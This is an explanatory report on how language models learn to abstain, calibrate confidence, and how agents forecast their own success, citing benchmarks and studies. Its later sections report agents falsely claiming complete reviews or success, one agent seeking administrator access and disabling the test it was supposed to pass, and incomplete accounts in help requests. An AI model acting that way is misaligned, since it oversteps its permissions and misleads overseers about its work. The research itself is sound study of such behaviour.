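| Date | Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10* |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49%* | 4.8 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20* |
| November 2026, revised questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69%* | 46 |
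| November 2026, revised questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 11% | 54 |

The accuracy figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate comes from an Italian news article, Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, which attributes it to the same benchmark.

Out of 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would get about 680 right and 220 wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 590 right and 50 wrong. Fable gives more correct answers, whether from knowledge or guessing, but Carbon leads because it makes far fewer errors. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable would be ahead. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 450 points and Fable only about 20. The order changes at a penalty of roughly 0.5, so Fable is the better choice only for someone who would accept an answer with about a one-in-three chance of being right.

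A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how readily it abstains. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported in March 2026 that a model well behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's general index had set a record for not guessing, with a hallucination rate of 22%. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A low rate can mean that a model is good at recognising what it does not know, or that it declines to answer nearly every question.

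For the same reason, the model that hallucinates least is not necessarily the most useful. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis gives a lower hallucination rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's index was not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

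The benchmark has begun to affect a mainstream ranking, as Kalai and colleagues hoped such scoring would. According to Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to the share of non-hallucinations. Combining the two in this way can lower a model's score when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong, and declines 100. If it learns the answers to 50 of the questions it declined, its hallucination rate rises from 69% to 81%, because the same 220 errors are now divided by the 270 questions it did not get right, instead of 320. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, the model would gain 0.5 points for accuracy and lose about 0.6 for hallucination. The original penalty of one point per error does not have this flaw.

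### Teaching a model from examples of its own ignorance

The most direct way to train abstention is to show the model which questions it got wrong. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, does so in four steps, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their reimplementation:

1. Ask the starting model every training question and check its answers.
2. Write a target response for each question. It contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
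3. Fine-tune the model to reproduce these responses.
4. In use, treat "I am unsure" as abstaining.

Other versions replace the answer with "I don't know". Either way, the labels describe the model as it was before training. Fine-tuning changes what the model knows, so some labels become outdated, and rechecking thousands of answers takes time. R-Tuning also trains the model to state facts it did not know, which risks increasing hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

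Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores the model's current answers. TruthRL (2026) usually gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the same values as the *AA-Omniscience* index. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model writes five responses to each question, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the model abstains in all five, they earn the same reward and it learns nothing from them. This may help explain why trained models tend to settle at a cautious level of abstention.

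### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to say how sure it is, leaving the user to decide whether that is sure enough. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

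Brier score = (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

A lower Brier score is better, so training subtracts it from the point for a right answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − [p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²]

The part in brackets is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, whereas stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model would earn 0.6 on average whatever confidence it stated.

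With a calibration reward alone, a model could give an obviously wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect Brier score. The point for correctness removes the incentive to do this. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the expected reward is p², which increases with p.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration. It also reports that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often make confidence less reliable and wrong answers more common on subjects outside the training.

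### Rewarding consistency

KnowRL, a method by Kale and Dhami, rewards a model for giving consistent judgements about which tasks are feasible, and it needs no correct answers. The model judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so a split of six to two earns 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Each round covers 50 to 60 tasks that the model has invented, and those with high agreement become examples for the next round.

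The reward measures agreement, so the model can raise it by choosing tasks that are easy to judge. Kale and Dhami saw this when their models began to produce tasks that were far too simple or far too complicated. They added filters that removed near-duplicates, garbled text and tasks with words such as "image" and "video", which a text-only model can reject at once.

They tested the models both on tasks the models had generated themselves and on SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions:

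| Model | Self-generated tasks, before and after | Outside questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.6% → 43.0% | 56.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 39.2% → 48.3% | 62.2% → 68.3% |

The first pair of figures is accuracy and the second is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Much of the improvement on familiar tasks seems to carry over to the outside questions. Progress had nearly stopped after 25 to 30 rounds. The study compares each model only with its untrained version, so it cannot show whether the same effort on labelled examples would have achieved more.

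### Better answers or better abstention

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues questioned whether a falling error rate shows that a model that learns to abstain has learned to recognise gaps in its knowledge. Reinforcement learning also rewards right answers, so the error rate may fall because the model answers more questions correctly.

The usual scores can't show how well a model decides when to answer, because they depend on how often it answers. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. Neither score shows which model is better at deciding when to answer, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the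 5% of questions it was most confident about.

They therefore compare methods at the same coverage. Let c be the coverage and r₀ the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. The error rate among the answered questions is then exactly

risk = r₀ ÷ c − G_ans − ((1 − c) ÷ c) × G_dis

G_ans measures how much the method improves the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures how well the model abstains. It is the share of questions the model declined to answer that the starting model had got wrong.

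One of their nine comparisons shows how this works. TruthRL trained Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and the resulting model answered 72.7% of the test questions. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold on the untrained model's semantic entropy so that it answered the same share. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Threshold on the starting model | TruthRL |
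|---|---|---|
| Errors when the starting model answers everything | 398 | 398 |
| Errors removed by withholding 273 questions | 237 | 235 |
| Net errors removed by changed answers | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Error rate | 22% | 16% |

TruthRL made 43 fewer errors, but its abstention did not contribute to that lead. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, the starting model had got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong, about the same share as with semantic entropy. A researcher who used average token probability, a much weaker signal, as the baseline would have credited TruthRL with better judgement about when to abstain.

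The split has one weakness. It judges every withheld question by the starting model's answer, although training may have changed what the model would have answered. Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that does not depend on it. They trained models only for accuracy, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then withheld answers using a probe fitted to the trained model's internal state. They call this combination TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". The table gives average error rates among answered questions, and each row compares the methods at the coverage of the one named first:

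| Method trained to abstain | Its error rate | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a variant with adjustable rewards | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on a model with no extra training. TruthRL did much better than the probe, but training the model for accuracy closed the gap. In 27 comparisons, which include two other settings of TruthRL's abstention reward, TAPS had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 and was 1.5 percentage points better on average. That average depends on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, on which TAPS was ahead by about 5 points. On the other two models, it was behind by 0.3. The two approaches therefore seem about equally good, which still weakens the claim that a model has to learn to abstain.

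Some evidence suggests that abstention training teaches something extra. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three question sets. All of the results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions. Each model was trained and tested on questions from the same collection, so the study does not establish whether either approach would work on a new subject.

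TAPS trains a model with the kind of right-or-wrong reward that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. The two positions are compatible, because guessing does little harm if a separate component withholds doubtful answers. But many people use a model without such a component, and their only protection is the model's own statements of uncertainty.

### Declining too often

A model that learns to say "I don't know" can also say it about questions it would have answered correctly. In the experiments above, the starting model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that the TruthRL-trained model declined to answer. The share was 29% for Llama on TriviaQA, where the starting model made fewer mistakes and so had fewer wrong answers to withhold.

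Some improvements reduce errors at almost no cost in right answers, such as the instruction that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote. Once a model's confidence ranks its answers as well as it can, however, further caution gives up right answers to avoid wrong ones. The results for Qwen2.5-7B with accuracy training and semantic entropy show the rate of exchange on 1,000 TriviaQA questions:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
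|---|---|---|
| 727 | 599 | 128 |
| 486 | 460 | 26 |

The stricter threshold avoids about 100 errors but loses about 140 right answers. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a threshold t of about 0.57. The stricter system therefore declines too often under the scoring of *AA-Omniscience*, which weights the two equally, but it is the better system under a penalty of 3 per error.

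If a system writes an answer to every question and a separate score decides whether to release it, an operator who finds the system too cautious can lower the threshold. A model that has learned to abstain can't be adjusted this way. TruthRL trained a new model for each of three abstention rewards, yet coverage varied by less than five percentage points across them in eight of the nine settings. Adding a probe can make such a model decline more questions, but it can't release answers to the questions the model already declines, because the model hasn't written any.

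## How well AI agents forecast their own success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running commands, and reading each result before it chooses the next action. Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can estimate its chances of success at several points. It can make a forecast before starting, when it could still turn the job down, revise it while working, when it could stop or ask for help, and judge the result afterwards, when a person could still check it.

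Long tasks also make unnoticed errors more harmful, because later steps build on them. If each of 98 actions had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, the agent would succeed only about 37% of the time. Agents can do better by noticing and undoing mistakes, but some can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything in the outside world. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

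Some mistakes give an agent no sign that anything went wrong. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software. A wrong field name produced an error message, which the agent could act on, but a breach of company policy usually produced none. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

### Forecasts before the work starts

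In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them try. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not use it to solve the problem before giving its forecast.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at ranking the problems they could solve above those they could not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank problems better, though most of them were worse at ranking than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

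In a second experiment, each model received nine consecutive offers of $1 to solve a problem, with a $1 penalty for a wrong solution. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see the results of the offers it had accepted earlier. Each problem was equally likely to be one that every tested model had solved or one that every model had failed, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

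GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or decisions and roughly broke even. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which problems it could solve. A model can profit from a mediocre ranking of contracts if it is selective enough. For example, if 35 of the 50 most promising contracts in a set of 100 are solvable, along with 15 of the other 50, accepting all 100 earns nothing, while accepting only the promising 50 earns 35 − 15 = $20.

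All the models remained overconfident. Their average forecasts stayed above 50% even after repeated failures, though the models were instructed to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. These failures were also fairly easy to predict, because a problem that every model fails is probably hard in ways that any model could notice. The test does not show whether a model can predict failures peculiar to itself.

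### Sound decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their stated forecasts. For each model, they looked for a confidence threshold above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and they let the threshold vary with the money the model had won or lost so far. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. Given their forecasts, the models chose roughly rationally and somewhat cautiously, but the forecasts were inaccurate.

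Take a bet that wins 1 or loses 1. An agent that believes it has a 70% chance of winning expects to gain

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

and accepts. If its true chance is 30%, the bet is worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and declining would have cost nothing. The step from estimate to decision is correct, so an agent that reasoned better from the same estimate would lose the same amount.

An overestimate does this damage only when it leads the agent to accept a task it should decline. If the true chance of success were 55%, the agent would be right to accept, even if it still believed the chance was 70%.

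### Confidence over the course of a task

In a third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, agents' forecasts did not reliably improve as they learned more about their task. The researchers gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software faults to repair, with up to 70 actions for each, and asked for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ranked successes above failures significantly better in their forecasts after submission than in their first forecasts. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

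The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks improved at first and then became worse than it had been at the start. The models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to complete, which helped to separate those tasks from the ones they failed. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they were failing.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of success made before, during and after an agent's work on 100 harder software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, made the forecasts. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the work it saw the partial repair, and afterward it saw the finished one.

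| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 77% success rate for its finished repairs, but 22% succeeded. This was the widest gap among forecasts made after the work. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish riskier tasks from safer ones.

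Confidence fell during the work for all three models, but it fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. Claude's fell by an average of 46 percentage points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones. An operator who stopped a run whenever confidence fell would therefore have stopped successful runs as readily as failing ones.

The two studies found that confidence changed in different directions during a task, with Claude Sonnet models growing more confident as they worked in Barkan and colleagues' study. The difference may arise because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to examine the first agent's unfinished attempt for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed. Neither study gives operators much reason to assume that later forecasts are better.

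Seeing the finished repair may have made the forecasts less useful. The AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures, was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. In one case, the first forecast was 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The forecast rose to 82% after a plausible repair, but the repair failed.

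### Looking for bugs in finished work

In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs and cases the repair did not handle before estimating the chance of success. This lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 percentage points and improved calibration for all three models, but roughly doubled the cost of each review.

One failed repair was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

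Not all of the improvement came from discoveries like this. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by 11 points on good repairs and 12 on bad ones, so the new instruction made its forecasts lower without making them better at separating good repairs from bad. A simple statistical correction to its ordinary forecasts reduced the calibration error much more than the instruction did, from 0.42 to 0.01. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on bad repairs and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Forecasts should fall more on bad repairs, as these did, but neither difference was statistically significant.

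### Small and frontier models on terminal tasks

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight frontier model with 744 billion parameters, with two 9-billion-parameter models. The models used a computer's command line to do tasks such as configuring a service or repairing a program. Each model forecast its chance of success on each task from the description alone, then attempted the task 32 times.

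| Model | Success, easier set | Overestimate | Success, harder set | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The larger model was clearly better calibrated, but much of its advantage on the easier set came from succeeding more often rather than from making lower forecasts. Adding the columns gives average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. A model that always forecast 80% would become better calibrated just by improving at the tasks, until its success rate reached 80%.

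The Brier scores, where lower is better, show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier set, and the small models scored 0.30 and 0.40. But GLM-5.2 would have done slightly better, at about 0.20, if it had forecast its own average success rate of 73% for every task, even though that forecast would give no warning about any particular task.

On a task that involved setting up authentication for a web connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The forecasts may have reflected how manageable the task looked, which was the same for both models.

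GLM-5.2 had a clearer advantage when judging finished work. When each model picked the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-5.2's choice was correct on 65% of the easier tasks, compared with 54% and 55% for the small models. Choosing at random would have scored 42%, and choosing perfectly 85%. Because the study included only one frontier model, it cannot show how much of this difference is due to size.

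### Whether forecasts improve with capability

Calibration probably improves as models become more capable, but the evidence that they get better at picking out their own failures is weak. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that newer models' confidence matched their actual success rates much more closely on two sets of agent tasks, especially within the Claude family. But on one of those sets, a test of general assistant work called GAIA, models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had stagnated or got worse. The main evidence that this ability does improve is that newer Claude models were better at ranking the short Python problems by how likely they were to solve them.

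The closest evidence for the newest frontier models is about forecasts of time rather than success. *AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long each task would take them. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median actual times were 10, 13 and 6 minutes, respectively. Their forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. Unlike the models that forecast success, they erred on the side of caution. However, a model may be able to judge how long a task will take without knowing whether it will complete it.

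*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about what recent models report after finishing a task. Twelve models were asked to review collections of files that fit within their working memory. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs, and in 80% of those runs the report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

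| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Of those, reviews that disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. These claims are reports of past work rather than forecasts, and an incomplete review can still find the important defects. But the agent already had a record of the files it had opened, so it could have warned that its review was incomplete without estimating anything.

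### When an agent should stop or ask

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent keeps a running estimate of its chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when that has the higher expected value. Suppose success is again worth 1 and failure −1, and using a helper with a 90% chance of success subtracts 0.2. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent should ask whenever its own chance is below 80%. If its true chance is 30%, an agent that estimates 70% will still ask, but one that estimates 90% will attempt the task itself and lose 0.4 on average. Help on these terms protects against moderate overconfidence but not against the 99% forecasts that Gemini gave.

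Developers can reduce an agent's overconfidence by training it on the outcomes of earlier tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent in simulated household tasks, reducing its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its forecast would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to hand over a task than for deciding whether to restart an attempt.

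In web research, an agent's confidence may best predict its success when measured at the end of the search. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models stated their confidence at every step of long searches. Confidence at the final step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal tested halfway through exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence halfway through might have been about an idea they would soon drop.

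By their figures, about 620 of every 1,000 runs would fail. An operator who treated confidence below 90% as a sign of failure would stop roughly 930 runs at the halfway point, including some 335 that would have succeeded. Applied at the end, the same rule would flag about 535 runs, of which only about 64 had succeeded. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also gave more right answers than making the agent pause and rethink midway, for a similar number of steps.

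An AUROC of 0.85 is far above what Kaddour and colleagues found for finished software repairs. This may be because a wrong repair can look complete, while a research agent that has failed may have found no page that fits the question. The reviewers of the repairs also could not run tests. In command-line tasks, where earlier actions limit later ones, Li and colleagues found that confidence halfway through already predicted success moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

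Sometimes an agent doesn't need to forecast failure, because its environment shows that it cannot finish the task. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change, to software repairs that were otherwise solvable. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, eight frontier models collected enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs. But in about a third of the runs, the agent continued until it had used all 80 steps. In one of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step 5, but went on to seek administrator access and disable the test it was supposed to pass.

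Giving agents a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, but also led to a few unnecessary requests. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added an external monitor that recognised the pattern of evidence and prompted the agent to review its remaining work. Once the obstacle was removed, the model's success rate was 21.8% with the monitor and 7.6% without. Agents nearly always named the obstacle when they asked for help, but in more than a third of requests they described only part of what they had already done and tested, which the person taking over would need to know.
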